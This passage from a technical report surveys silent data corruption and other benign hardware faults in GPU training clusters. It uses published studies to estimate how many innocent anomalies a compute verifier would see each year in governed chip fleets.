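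Closer measurement can also hide a defect. Zheng and colleagues recorded intermediate results on two defective GPUs to find where the errors began. Both GPUs made fewer errors than without the recording, probably because the extra work changed the timing of the calculations. Invalid numbers also appeared that were absent from the original run. In a separate test, checking the output of every operation made training take nearly eight times as long, so an operator could not run such detailed checks all the time.

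Diagnostics can even create anomalies. Wan and colleagues describe a case in which EUD accidentally removed a setting that fixed the GPUs' clock frequency. The GPUs then ran at a lower frequency than expected, which slowed training. The slowdown from this routine health test would have looked like a loss of computing power to a verifier who compares work done with chip-hours.

### Mismatches between healthy GPUs

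Healthy chips can also give different bits because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from 1.00, each sum rounds back to 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

A network fault can change the order in which a cluster adds up results from its GPUs. Communication software chooses how to combine the results according to which links are available. If a network card fails, the software may choose a different route, which changes the sum slightly even though every GPU works correctly. Zheng and colleagues ran the same training configuration on several network layouts and found noticeable differences in loss. A broken network card could therefore cause a verifier's recomputation not to match the original.

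Fixing and recording the order of communication, as ByteDance does, avoids this. A verifier would need the operator to do this during the original run, because changing settings afterwards cannot recover an unrecorded order.

Using fewer GPUs for the rerun creates a similar problem. On a smaller cluster, training software may divide the work differently and choose different programs for the same calculation. Zheng and colleagues compared runs on 64 and 128 healthy GPUs and found a larger difference in loss than a defective GPU caused in a 64-GPU run. A verifier who repeated the work on a smaller cluster could therefore mistake ordinary rounding differences for corruption. SDCHunter avoids this by reducing only the number of model copies, so each copy still divides its work the same way.

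The verifier and operator can avoid these mismatches by agreeing on the software and settings in advance, so the mismatches should make up a small share of alarms under deterministic replay. Under a looser scheme, they could easily outnumber hardware faults.

### The share that remains unexplained

Three records give a rough idea of how often an investigation finds no cause. ByteDance resolved 22.7% of failures with a plain restart after its tests had found nothing. Of the 21 server failures in the Solar Open run, four had no known cause (19%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 42%). Of the 21 AEGIS warnings, the six from the suspicious GPU had no confirmed cause (29%), or seven if the undescribed warning also had none (33%).

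Together, these figures suggest that operators with good monitoring fail to explain about a fifth to a third of their alarms. Their agreement is weaker than it looks, because the ByteDance and Solar Open figures cover failures that disrupted training, while the AEGIS figure covers statistical warnings. Counting GPUs instead of warnings also changes the AEGIS figure. It would be 7% (1 of 14) with one suspicious GPU beside the 13 confirmed ones, and 28% (5 of 18) after adding the three GPUs from the warm-up phase and one for the undescribed warning.

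For lost contact, the estimate of a fifth to a third could be too low, because a verifier could see several unexplained silences from a single unexplained server lockup, like those on Delta. It could also be too high, because many of the failures that ByteDance cleared with a restart may have been brief network problems that would not have stopped a chip from answering a later request.

The share of failed recomputations left without a confirmed fault depends mainly on which tests the operator can run. If vendor diagnostics find between 25% and 70% of SDC-defective GPUs, they would leave 30% to 75% without a confirmed fault. An operator that had kept the saved model, the data and the communication order could confirm many more faults by replaying the exact work. ByteDance usually confirmed a defective GPU this way within an hour, though a GPU that corrupts one replay in 100 million could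 still go undetected.

A reasonable working range is therefore a fifth to a third for alarms in general, and 30% to 75% for defective chips behind failed recomputations when the operator has only vendor diagnostics. Both ranges come from ordinary clusters, where engineers could stop investigating once training worked again. Operators of governed chips would have more reason to keep investigating, but they might also have to prove the cause to someone who did not trust their logs.

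## Controlled experiments on faulty and healthy GPUs

In a production fleet, engineers have to infer which chip is faulty from the errors it causes. In controlled experiments, researchers know which machine is faulty because they either start with one they know is defective or introduce the fault themselves. They can then run the same work with and without the fault and compare the results. These experiments show what benign corruption looks like and what a verifier has to keep constant for a mismatch to be informative. They can't show how often faults occur in the field, because the researchers choose how many faults to study.

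### Training on servers known to be defective

Ma, Pei and colleagues at Amazon and Harvard trained the same language models on 15 healthy servers and on 15 that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption (*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, 2025). They describe the chips only as accelerators, so the chips may not be GPUs. *Don't Predict, Prioritize*, which ranked servers by failure history, is a separate paper whose first two authors also have the surnames Ma and Pei.

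The provider tests every server on installation and again when a customer returns it. The tests include a short training run with known correct results. Some of the 15 defective servers passed these tests at first and began to fail only after use in training, as did many of ByteDance's defective GPUs.

A compiler fixed the order of every operation, and all the healthy servers then produced identical bits, so any difference on a defective server came from its hardware. Fifteen servers is a small sample, but it shows that healthy chips of one type can match bit for bit, as deterministic replay requires.

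One error changes everything a model computes afterwards, so in their most detailed experiment Ma and colleagues corrected errors during training. Each defective server trained a model in step with a healthy one. After every attention and feed-forward computation (the two main parts of each layer), software compared the two results and replaced the defective server's with the healthy server's. Over 4,500 training steps, 12 of the 15 defective servers produced at least one wrong value. Node 11 got about one value in 35 wrong in one type of computation, while Node 15 failed in only one type, where it got one value in 135 trillion wrong, probably a handful in the whole run.

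In another experiment, the researchers corrected the defective server only once per training step, by copying the healthy server's weights to it. They measured errors in the *gradient*, the set of numbers that determines how training adjusts each weight. This time all 15 servers made errors. The table compares the two experiments for six of them.

| Server | Wrong values in attention's forward pass, with correction after every computation | Largest gradient error, with correction after every step |
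|---|---|---|
| Node 11 | 1 in 35 | 5.1% |
| Node 10 | 1 in 209 | 1.0% |
| Node 1 | 1 in 65,000 | 3.7% |
| Node 14 | 1 in 15 billion | 3.7% |
| Node 15 | None | 0.04% |
| Node 3 | None | Practically zero |

Node 14 is the most useful case for a verifier. It made almost no errors when software checked every computation, but its gradient was wrong at every step when software intervened less often. Ma and colleagues suggest that the constant checks left the chips idle more of the time, which made errors less frequent. The models also differed in size, so the comparison is imperfect, but ByteDance's engineers saw the same effect when they recorded intermediate results on two defective GPUs. A verifier who wants to reproduce an error should therefore load the suspect chip as heavily as the original job did.

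Errors also came in bursts. On Nodes 7 and 14, most of the training had no errors. Nodes 10 and 11 made far more errors in the first few steps than later, probably because starting a run puts extra load on the system. A verifier who recomputed only a few short stretches of a job could easily miss the bursts.

Finally, the researchers let training run for 2,500 steps without correcting any errors. The loss on every defective server was nearly identical to the loss on a healthy one, but the weights drifted away from the correct values. Node 13 matched its healthy partner exactly for 450 steps and then diverged quickly. Most servers drifted at a similar speed, even though some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that errors only start the drift, and that training itself then increases it.

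This is a problem for any check that accepts small differences in the weights. A single wrong value may eventually cause as large a difference as millions of wrong values, so the size of the difference is a poor measure of how much corruption occurred. The difference also grows over time, so the same error might pass if the operator saved the model every 10 steps but fail if it saved every 1,000.

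The harm to the finished model also depends on luck. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on multiple-choice questions as well. On one set of questions, the model from the healthy server got 91% right. Most of the models from defective servers did about as well, and their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than if the training data had been shuffled differently. But on Node 6 the loss jumped near the end of training, and the resulting model got every question wrong. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, another study on real defective hardware, reports that the impact correlates strongly with training stability.

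All 15 defective servers had failed the provider's tests, so the sample leaves out defects that such tests miss. ByteDance's trials of diagnostic tools suggest there are many such defects.

### Simulated faults in a GPU's circuits

Researchers who simulate a fault can choose exactly where it occurs. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated an Nvidia data-center GPU at the level of individual logic gates. They introduced *stuck-at faults*, in which one point in the circuit is always 0 or always 1, and ran 63 small programs. This took more than three million simulator hours, even though the model included only two of the GPU's many processor blocks.

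Of the roughly 53,000 combinations of simulated fault and program that had any visible effect, nearly half (about 25,000) silently corrupted the output. The other 28,000 made the program hang or triggered an error message.

The silent faults corrupted about 600 million values in total:

| Type of wrong value | Share of corrupted values |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Other ordinary number | 48.31% |
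| Infinity or "not a number" (NaN, the result of an invalid calculation) | 1.01% |

Training software commonly checks for NaNs and infinities, but they made up only about 1% of the wrong values here. The setup may partly explain the high share of zeros. The output memory contained zeros at the start, so a fault that stopped a calculation from running left those zeros in place. In a real training job, that memory might still hold numbers from an earlier calculation, and the fault would leave those instead.

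The percentages also count values rather than faults, so the faults that corrupted the most values have the most influence on the totals. Each silent case corrupted about 24,000 values on average. Faults in the control circuits, which schedule the GPU's work, often corrupted 20% to 75% of a processor block's output, mostly with zeros. Faults in the arithmetic circuits usually corrupted fewer values, but the arithmetic circuits take up most of the chip's area, so a random defect is more likely to land there.

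Many simulations of SDC flip a single bit, but Tung and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of the bit-flip errors changed only one bit. In Alibaba's study of CPUs, the figure was 72% to 98%. Tung and colleagues also found that the wrong values tended to appear at regular intervals in memory. GPUs run calculations in groups of 32 that share some of their circuits, so one bad circuit can affect, for example, every eighth or every sixteenth result.

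Regular spacing could help a verifier recognize a hardware fault, but only if the verifier can see the wrong values. Many protocols would store only a *hash*, a short code computed from the full result. Comparing two hashes would reveal a mismatch but not where the wrong values were. Keeping part of each mismatched result, as AEGIS does, would preserve some of the pattern.

The simulations covered only one type of permanent fault. Real defects can also make a signal arrive too late, perhaps only at certain temperatures or voltages. Tung and colleagues argue that these faults would spread through the same circuits and leave similar patterns. ByteDance's defective GPUs, which provide a partial check on this, varied widely. Zheng and colleagues tested three of them on matrix multiplication. One produced errors smaller than 0.001, and another produced errors on the order of 10,000. The GPU with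 the small errors failed only on inputs within certain ranges, so a rerun with different data might have missed its defect.

### Injected faults in training runs

In *LLM-PRISM*, researchers from Nvidia and two universities simulated faults in parts of the H100's design and collected more than 6,000 error patterns. They then trained small GPT-2 models 7,664 times on 16 real H100s, while software applied these patterns to the results of one GPU. They used real GPUs for the training because simulating an entire run gate by gate would take far too long.

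The researchers judged each finished model by its *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text. They counted a model as unchanged if its perplexity was within 1% of the normal value, because healthy runs also varied by up to 1%. Between 57% and 76% of runs stayed within this limit, depending on the model and the format used to store its numbers. The table gives the results for the smaller model in three common formats. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 covers a wider range of numbers with less precision. FP8 uses eight bits.

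| Number format | Perplexity unchanged | Perplexity changed | Training crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| BF16 | 67% | 6% | 27% |
| FP8 | 58% | 0.5% | 42% |

These shares depend on how often the researchers made each fault occur, so they do not predict how many real defective GPUs would be harmless. Faults that occurred in at most 1% of training steps had no detectable effect on perplexity, while faults that occurred in at least 5% of steps often had a detectable effect.

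Some damaged runs would have been hard to notice. In one group, the loss settled above its normal level without producing a NaN. In another, the loss looked normal while the weights drifted away from their correct values. Some models with near-normal perplexity still did worse on two language tests.

The location of a fault mattered too. Errors in the weight gradients did little harm, partly because training averages these gradients across all the GPUs. With 16 GPUs, averaging reduces an error on one GPU to a sixteenth of its size. Errors in the forward pass affect later calculations before any averaging.

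The patterns in *LLM-PRISM* favor single-bit flips, even though several of the same researchers found in the gate-level study that these are a minority. More realistic errors might therefore have changed the results of *LLM-PRISM*, though it is hard to say in which direction.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) of TU Berlin trained models on a single Nvidia L40S GPU to test which bit flips affect training. They flipped chosen bits just before the GPU multiplied two matrices and restored them afterwards, so that only the calculation was wrong. The flips measurably affected the final loss only when they hit the *exponent*, the part of a number that sets its order of magnitude, and not when they hit the sign or digits.

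Tung and colleagues found that faults flip exponent bits less often than other bits. Together, the two studies suggest that most bit-flip errors would leave no visible trace in the loss, but they would still change the weights. When Altenbernd and colleagues repeated the test on exponent and sign bits, every run ended with different weights from the healthy run, even when the loss was the same. A verifier who compared bits would therefore catch errors that an operator watching the loss would miss.

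Less frequent faults were also harder to see in the loss. In one test, the loss after 1,000 steps was normally 4.30. It rose to 7.38 when Altenbernd and colleagues injected a fault at every step, and to 4.77 with a fault in one step out of 10. At one step in 100 it was 4.33, and at one in 1,000 it was 4.30 again. They chose rates well above those in the field as a stress test, so real faults would usually be even harder to see.

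An extreme error can cancel a whole training step. To keep training stable, software usually multiplies every number in the gradient by τ/‖g‖ when the gradient's size ‖g‖ exceeds a limit τ. A fault that makes ‖g‖ infinite makes this factor zero, and the model learns nothing from that step's data. Altenbernd and colleagues warn that in a large job, one faulty GPU could waste the work thousands of others did in a step. A verifier who repeated the step on healthy hardware would get different weights, even though the operator had done all the work it declared.

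The TU Berlin experiments may not represent typical defects, because they corrupted only 16-bit matrix multiplications. Of the 23 defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, only four first showed their defect in an ordinary matrix multiplication. ByteDance tested those four in different formats. All four computed correctly in the 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16 but failed in others, mainly 32-bit and 64-bit formats.

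The Amazon and Harvard study provides similar evidence. Ma and colleagues tried to detect errors with checksums on matrix multiplications, a simpler version of the method in AEGIS. The checksums often flagged errors on Node 14 but few or none on the other defective servers. Altenbernd and colleagues take this as a sign that the faults were outside the matrix multiplication circuits. If such faults are common, AEGIS may have missed some defective GPUs, because its checksums cover only matrix multiplication and attention.

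### Transient and permanent faults

According to *LLM-PRISM*, much of the earlier research on hardware errors in AI models simulated transient faults by flipping a bit once. This makes training look more robust than it is, because a permanent fault recurs before the model has recovered. In the TU Berlin study, a fault lasting one training step left the loss at its normal value of 4.30, while one lasting nine consecutive steps raised it to 4.35.

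The evidence also suggests that permanent faults cause most of the corruption in real clusters. Altenbernd and colleagues describe silent corruption from radiation and similar causes as comparatively rare on Earth. Zheng and colleagues attribute most of ByteDance's incidents to defective GPUs, with an occasional defective CPU. Every GPU that AEGIS identified later produced more errors.

Of these, the AEGIS result is the strongest evidence. SDCHunter confirms a defect by reproducing it, and Amazon's servers entered the study because they had failed a test, so neither method would be likely to confirm a fault that occurred only once. AEGIS could also have caught a transient error, because it checks results during the original run, but Lei and colleagues had only 18 incidents.

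The pattern of wrong values might help a verifier distinguish transient faults from permanent ones. Tung and colleagues note that researchers can represent a transient fault as a simple bit flip in memory, whereas permanent faults in logic circuits often have structured effects. Many wrong values at regular intervals would therefore suggest a permanent fault. A single flipped bit would be ambiguous, because a permanent fault can cause one too.

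### When healthy hardware disagrees

Because of rounding, healthy GPUs can produce different bits if they add the same numbers in different orders. Even a single GPU can give different results from run to run, because some operations let many threads add numbers to the same total in whatever order they finish. When Zheng and colleagues repeated one such operation on the same inputs, the results differed from their average by up to about 0.003. Fixing the order made the results identical.

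Changing the cluster can shift the training loss more than a defective GPU does. In the ByteDance tests mentioned earlier, the loss shifted by amounts on the order of 0.01 between network layouts and on the order of 1 between cluster sizes. A verifier therefore cannot set a loss tolerance that accepts every honest rerun and still catches faulty hardware, unless the rerun closely matches the original setup.

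ByteDance's deterministic training avoids these differences with a measured slowdown of less than 0.01%. Zheng and colleagues report that it also cut debugging time by 70%, which would give operators a reason to adopt it even without a verifier. But to keep the order of additions fixed, ByteDance has to stop its communication software from adapting to a damaged link. A job with a bad link would presumably run more slowly until someone repaired the link, and the measured slowdown may not include such delays.

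### Conditions for a clean comparison

*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) details what two training runs must have in common for their bits to match. It describes a debugging tool of the same name, which ByteDance uses to compare a suspicious run with a trusted one. The tool computes a fingerprint of the inputs and outputs of each major operation, such as an attention block, then looks for the first operation at which the two runs differ. The table lists what must match for the comparison to be meaningful.

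| What has to match | Why a mismatch could occur otherwise |
|---|---|
| Saved state, including the weights, optimizer and position in the data | The runs start from different points |
| Random numbers and order of the training data | The runs process different examples or make different random choices |
| Mathematical routines and precision settings | The GPU may round differently or add in another order |
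| Method and order of communication | The cluster may combine the GPUs' results in another order |
| Way of splitting each calculation across GPUs | Partial sums contain different groups of numbers |

Zhou and colleagues have matched runs from different versions of ByteDance's code, and even from different training frameworks, as long as both runs carried out the same mathematical steps. If the runs split a calculation differently, OpGuard has a mode that carries out the full calculation without splitting it. A verifier might therefore be able to use its own trusted software instead of the operator's. But Zhou and colleagues consider exact agreement across different GPU generations, drivers and compilers fragile, because a single library upgrade can break it. A verifier would be safest using the same GPU model and software libraries as the operator.

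Even when all the conditions hold, a mismatch may come from a software bug. In one of ByteDance's training runs on about a thousand GPUs, an operation occasionally wrote a few wrong numbers because its threads interfered with one another. The first visible effect was a change of about 0.00001 in the loss after 3,080 steps. Engineers spent five days on repeated experiments without finding the cause. A verifier could easily have blamed the error on a defective GPU, since it appeared on one GPU and only under rare conditions.

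Such bugs are common enough to matter. Over eight months, OpGuard helped engineers diagnose 20 bugs, and in a separate monitoring mode it detected more than 21 cases of SDC. The two counts cannot be used to estimate the ratio of bugs to hardware faults, because engineers used the two modes for different purposes. The SDC cases may also overlap with those that AEGIS and SDCHunter found at the same company.

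Some mismatches have no effect on the model. In one of ByteDance's main training frameworks, engineers found five places where the fingerprints differed for harmless reasons. Three involved unused numbers that pad out a block of data, and two involved records of the random-number generator's state. An engineer can quickly dismiss these, but a verifier and an operator would have to agree on a list of such exceptions beforehand, or the same differences would trigger an alarm at every check.

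## Estimated yearly anomalies in a governed fleet

Published failure rates allow a rough estimate of how many anomalies a verifier would see in a year if nobody tampered with any chips. The estimate is original arithmetic on rates from ordinary clusters, not a measurement. It uses this formula:

expected anomalies = chips × years × faults per GPU-year × share of those faults that the verifier's check would register

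Suppose 10,000 GPUs run for a year, benign faults occur at 2% per GPU-year, and the check registers half of them. The verifier should then expect 10,000 × 1 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 100 anomalies.

### Why the last factor is the least known

An operator can count its chips and roughly estimate their fault rate from other operators' records. The last factor depends on how the verifier's check works, and no verifier appears to have published results from a large fleet.

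Timed replies show how much this factor can vary. If a verifier contacts each chip at regular intervals, the average number of missed replies per fault is the average outage length divided by the interval. On Delta, the average outage of an A100 server lasted 0.9 hours, so each outage would cause an average of 0.9 missed replies with hourly checks and 0.04 with daily checks. The same 11,000 faults would therefore produce about 9,900 missed replies with hourly checks and about 410 with daily checks.

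Some faults would cause no missed replies, because they stop a job but leave the chip able to sign a message. Others would cause many, because technicians often take a whole server offline to repair one part, which would stop all eight of its GPUs from replying. The last factor can therefore be larger than one, so "share" is only a loose name for it.

Slow repairs would raise the yearly anomaly count further. *Blue Waters System and Component Reliability* describes a supercomputer at the University of Illinois where staff left a server down if a reboot did not fix it. They replaced broken servers in batches, at most once a week, so a daily check could have recorded several missed replies for one fault. A first failure can also trigger later ones, so *SSH-Net* counts only the first failure of each GPU in the Titan supercomputer, but a verifier's log would contain the later failures too.

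For serial numbers, the factor depends on how quickly the owner updates the directory. Suppose technicians replace 800 chips a year in a fleet of 100,000, and the owner takes two days to record each change. About four directory entries would be out of date at any moment. Inspectors who checked 2,980 randomly chosen chips a year, as in Shavit's proposal, would find one of these about once every eight years. A verifier who compared every serial number daily would see nearly all 800 changes.

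Published GPU fault rates differ by a factor of about five, but the choice of check can change the number of anomalies by much more.

### Published replacement rates

The number of chips that operators replace is the weakest input. The longest records come from Blue Waters and Titan, two older supercomputers that used the same Nvidia GPU, the K20X. On Blue Waters, Bode and colleagues count 123 replacements among 4,228 GPUs in about eight years, or 0.36% per GPU-year (95% interval 0.30% to 0.43%). This happens to match the rate for Delta's A100s.

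Titan's rate was about 30 times higher than that of Blue Waters, even though most of the Blue Waters GPUs came from the same manufacturing batch. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that by July 2017 Titan's operators had replaced 9,500 GPUs in a machine that held 18,688. That averages about 11% per GPU-year over the four and a half years from the start of 2013.

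Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* attributes the failures on Titan to silver sulfide corrosion of a resistor on the circuit board, not to a fault in the GPU chip. Technicians could not easily repair the board, so they replaced the whole unit. A verifier would have seen thousands of serial numbers change because of the corroded resistors.

Titan also had more GPU replacements than failures. Its operators replaced many GPUs before they failed, using an Nvidia model based on each GPU's age, location and exposure to heat. Zimmer and colleagues report that the model was more than 90% accurate when failures were at their peak. Still, some of the removed GPUs would have kept working for some time, and the verifier would have had no failure to match with each replacement's new serial number.

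The number of replacements also depends on the operator's repair policy. Cray, which maintained Blue Waters, at first replaced any CPU that seemed to have failed. Offline tests then showed that most of the removed CPUs worked, so from 2017 technicians tried a reboot first. Of 1,525 suspected CPU faults, Cray confirmed only 140 as failed processors. Replacing a CPU after every suspected fault would have meant about 11 times as many replacements as necessary. Nearly a third of the GPU faults required a new GPU, and a reboot was enough for the rest.

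Other evidence suggests that a heavily used training fleet would replace more GPUs than Delta did. Delta's H100s were replaced at a rate of 0.8% per GPU-year, but this is based on two replacements. If a third of the GPU interruptions in the Llama 3 run had led to a replacement, as on Blue Waters, the rate would have been 3.7%. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites an IBM figure of 2% to 5% hardware failures a month and says the vendor had to repair many of them. It does not say whether the percentage refers to servers or GPUs. If it refers to servers with eight GPUs, and each failure involves one GPU, the failure rate is 3% to 7.5% per GPU-year.

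Higher estimates of the failure rate have weaker support. TrendForce, a market research firm, relays an estimate that 9% of GPUs would fail each year and 27% over three years. This estimate counts every Llama 3 interruption from a faulty GPU or its memory as a failed GPU, but some of those GPUs presumably returned to service after a reset. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports a claim that GPUs last only one to three years, which would mean replacing at least a third of them annually. The outlet could not verify the source's identity, and the implied rate is about three times Titan's, which was itself high.

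Operators may also retire chips that still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) describes a data center with a limited power supply, where newer chips can earn several times as much per kilowatt as older ones. Once the gap is large enough, running the old chips no longer makes economic sense. These retirements could far outnumber hardware failures in some years, but the owner would know about them in advance and could declare them to the verifier.

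### Estimates for three fleet sizes

The table sets the last factor in the formula to one, which is equivalent to assuming one anomaly per fault. To get the estimate for a particular check, the verifier would multiply each count by that check's factor.

| Anomaly | Case | Source of the rate | Rate per GPU-year | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU faults that interrupt work | Low | Salpekar and colleagues | 3.2% | 320 | 3,200 | 32,000 |
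| | Central | Meta's Llama 3 record | 11% | 1,100 | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| | High | Lablup | 17% | 1,700 | 17,000 | 170,000 |
| Link faults | Low | Alibaba's link failures | 0.7% | 70 | 700 | 7,000 |
| | Central | Meta's Llama 3 record | 1.4% | 140 | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| | High | Kokolis and colleagues | 6% | 600 | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| Chips replaced | Low | Bode and colleagues | 0.36% | 36 | 360 | 3,600 |
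| | Central | Cui and colleagues, H100s | 0.8% | 80 | 800 | 8,000 |
| | High | Zimmer and colleagues | 11% | 1,100 | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| Newly found SDC-defective GPUs | Low | Salpekar and colleagues | 0.11% | 11 | 110 | 1,100 |
| | Central | Lei and colleagues | 0.33% | 33 | 330 | 3,300 |
| | High | Lei and colleagues, upper limit | 0.56% | 56 | 560 | 5,600 |
| Anomalies left unexplained | Low | 19% of low GPU and link faults | 0.7% | 70 | 700 | 7,000 |
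| | Central | 22.7% of central GPU and link faults | 2.8% | 280 | 2,800 | 28,000 |
| | High | 33% of high GPU and link faults | 7.7% | 770 | 7,700 | 77,000 |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some events more than once. A single GPU fault can interrupt a job, remain unexplained and still lead to a replacement.

The low rate for GPU faults includes only the processor and memory faults in Meta's later 32,000-GPU job. In this section, "link faults" are faults in the network between servers. TrendForce notes that Meta's count of faulty GPUs in the Llama 3 run includes failures of NVLink, the connection inside a server.

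The low rate for links comes from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), which cites a report from Alibaba that 0.057% of the links between a server's network cards and the nearest switch fail each month. That is about 0.7% a year, and the table assumes one link per GPU. Each month, 0.051% of those switches also suffer a critical error or crash. Alibaba connects each server to two switches so that it stays online if one fails. In a fleet built this way, many link faults would not cause a loss of contact.

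The last three rows use, in order, the shares of failures or warnings that remained unexplained at Lablup's cluster, in ByteDance's large jobs and among the AEGIS warnings. No one has measured the share for lost contact or changed serial numbers, so these rows are less certain than their ranges show.

### A fleet of 100,000 chips

At a rate of 11% per GPU-year, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would have about 11,000 faults a year that interrupt work, or 30 a day. If the faults were independent, the daily count would usually fall between 20 and 41. The low and high rates give averages of about 9 and 47 a day.

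The operator would also find roughly 250 to 330 SDC-defective GPUs a year, or five or six a week. The upper figure uses the AEGIS rate of 0.33%, and the lower uses the Llama 3 rate of 0.25%, which counts interruptions. Both figures depend on how thoroughly the operator checks for corruption. If it noticed only corruption that visibly disrupted training, the AEGIS data would imply about 75 incidents a year, and most of the defective GPUs would stay in service.

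On an average day, the operator would have 30 GPU faults, four link faults and two chip replacements. About eight of the 34 GPU and link faults would have no known cause. If each of these took one working day to investigate, the operator would need about a dozen full-time investigators.

### Recomputing 1,000 GPU-hours a day

Failed recomputations would be much rarer, because a verifier would repeat only a small part of the fleet's work. AEGIS identified 18 incidents of silent corruption in 35 million GPU-hours, or about 5 per 10 million. A verifier who replayed 1,000 GPU-hours of work every day would cover 365,000 GPU-hours a year and find about 0.2 mismatches caused by silent corruption, or one every five years.

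That amount of replay is small compared with the fleet's total work. A thousand GPU-hours is six minutes of a 10,000-GPU job, while 100,000 chips in constant use produce 2.4 million GPU-hours a day. To encounter ten incidents a year, the verifier would have to replay about 53,000 GPU-hours a day, or 2% of the fleet's work.

The figure of 0.2 is a lower bound because it counts only corruption that AEGIS detected. Lei and colleagues describe a GPU that got an estimated two in a billion matrix multiplications wrong, and AEGIS's sampled checks could easily miss errors that rare. A verifier who compared every output bit would catch any error in the replayed work that changed the output.

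If the verifier's own GPUs corrupt results as often as ByteDance's, the rerun adds 0.2 incidents a year, for a total of about 0.4. At the lower rate from the second half of the AEGIS deployment, 1,000 GPU-hours a day would produce 0.1 incidents a year, not counting errors in the rerun.

The calculation also assumes deterministic replay, because the 18 AEGIS incidents exclude ordinary rounding differences. If a verifier used a looser method and rounding caused a mismatch in 1 of every 100 daily replays, that would add 3.7 false mismatches a year, about 20 times as many as silent corruption in the original work causes.

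Link faults should add few mismatches if the operator fixes the order of communication. Lei and colleagues traced corruption to computation and memory but never to communication between GPUs. They suggest this is because communication hardware has several layers of error checking, more than the GPU's computing circuits have.

### Which assumptions matter most

The estimate depends most on what the check counts as an anomaly and on the assumption that no hidden defect affects much of the fleet. The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the rest of the central estimate the same.

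| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Daily contact checks instead of hourly ones | 24 times fewer missed replies |
| A hidden defect across the fleet, as on Titan | About 14 times as many replacements |
| Chips in their first months of use | 3 to 10 times as many faults |
| Strict screening of machines | 2.6 to 20 times fewer faults or incidents |
| Chips busy half the time | Half as many SDC incidents across the fleet; effect on other faults unclear |
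| Inference (running finished models) instead of training | – |
| B200s instead of H100s | 1.5 times as many GPU faults, or possibly no change |
| Faults in groups of 8 or 72 chips | Same average, with 2.8 or 8.5 times the standard deviation |

### Chip age and hidden defects

Zimmer and colleagues report that Titan had about one failure a week at first, though its operators had projected one a day. Failures began to rise after about two and a half years, and at the worst point Titan lost an average of 12 servers a day. Each server had one GPU, so the rate rose from 0.3% to 23% per GPU-year. A verifier who had set the normal rate from the first two years would have seen 84 times as many failures as expected at that point.

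Titan's peak rate is only about twice the table's central rate for GPU faults. Titan's GPUs started from a much lower rate than the H100s in the Llama 3 run, so a similar defect in a modern fleet might not multiply failures by 84. The rise would still make a forecast based on earlier years useless.

Replacing half of the GPUs left Titan with two groups that failed at different rates. Zimmer and colleagues use a simplified estimate of one failure a day among 9,500 newer GPUs and five a day among 9,188 older ones, or 3.8% and 20% per GPU-year. In a similar fleet, a verifier would need a separate expected failure rate for each group and a record of which chips belonged to which.

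A more predictable problem is that new chips fail more often. Errors on Delta's A100s were nearly ten times as frequent before regular service began as afterward. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a training platform with about 2,000 accelerators of a new type. The longest failure-free run of a large job rose from 24 hours in the first month to 80 hours in the fifth. This monthly maximum is noisy, and it fell to 26 hours in the third month, but overall it suggests roughly a threefold improvement. At ten times the central rate, a new fleet of 100,000 chips would have 300 GPU faults a day instead of 30.

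Between these two periods, a single rate may be adequate. Cui and colleagues found no clear trend in GPU errors during Delta's regular service. On Blue Waters, GPU faults increased noticeably in later years but remained manageable.

### Screening, use and type of work

The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes the largest improvement. Engineers running a cluster with thousands of GPUs reduced the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by working on recurring problems such as memory errors and invalid numbers. The paper does not specify whether these are percentages of servers or GPUs. It describes the original rate as high, so operators of a well-run fleet should not expect a similar twentyfold drop.

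The same engineers keep machines that have failed before out of large training runs, because these machines are more likely to fail again even after repair. A verifier would still have to check them, so the practice would reduce its anomaly count less than the operator's count of interrupted jobs.

Evidence conflicts on whether use affects GPU failure rates, even for the same GPU model. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found a strong correlation between use and failures on Titan. On Blue Waters, GPU use dropped substantially in 2020, but the failure rate stayed roughly flat from 2018 to 2021. Bode and colleagues conclude that age, not load, caused the failures. However, the GPUs were aging throughout, so lighter use could have offset the effect of age.

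Heat could explain why use mattered more on Titan. Failures there were more common where cooling was worse, and busy GPUs produce more heat. In a cooler fleet, use might matter less. Lighter use would also reduce silent corruption across the fleet, but it would not change the estimate of 0.2 mismatches a year, because the verifier would still replay 1,000 GPU-hours a day.

None of the rates in the estimate comes from a fleet that mainly runs inference, so the table leaves the effect of inference blank. Inference chips run smaller jobs than a flagship training run, so one fault interrupts less work. But a chip that stops responding looks the same to a verifier whatever job it was running.

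### Newer chips

The gap between Lablup's B200s and the Llama 3 run could be due to chance. A single multiplier would mislead anyway, because Delta's H100s had more memory errors than its A100s but almost no control-processor errors. A verifier relying on signed replies might see fewer anomalies from the newer chips, even if operators had to replace them more often.

Silent corruption is harder to predict. If defect rates vary as much between GPU designs as they did between Alibaba's CPU designs, the central estimate of 330 newly found defective GPUs per 100,000 could be badly wrong for the next generation.

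### Clustered faults

With 11,000 independent faults a year, the standard deviation is about 105, or 1% of the total. If faults instead occurred in groups of 72, a whole Blackwell rack at a time, it would rise to about 890, or 8%. That is still small compared with the gap between the low and high fault rates.

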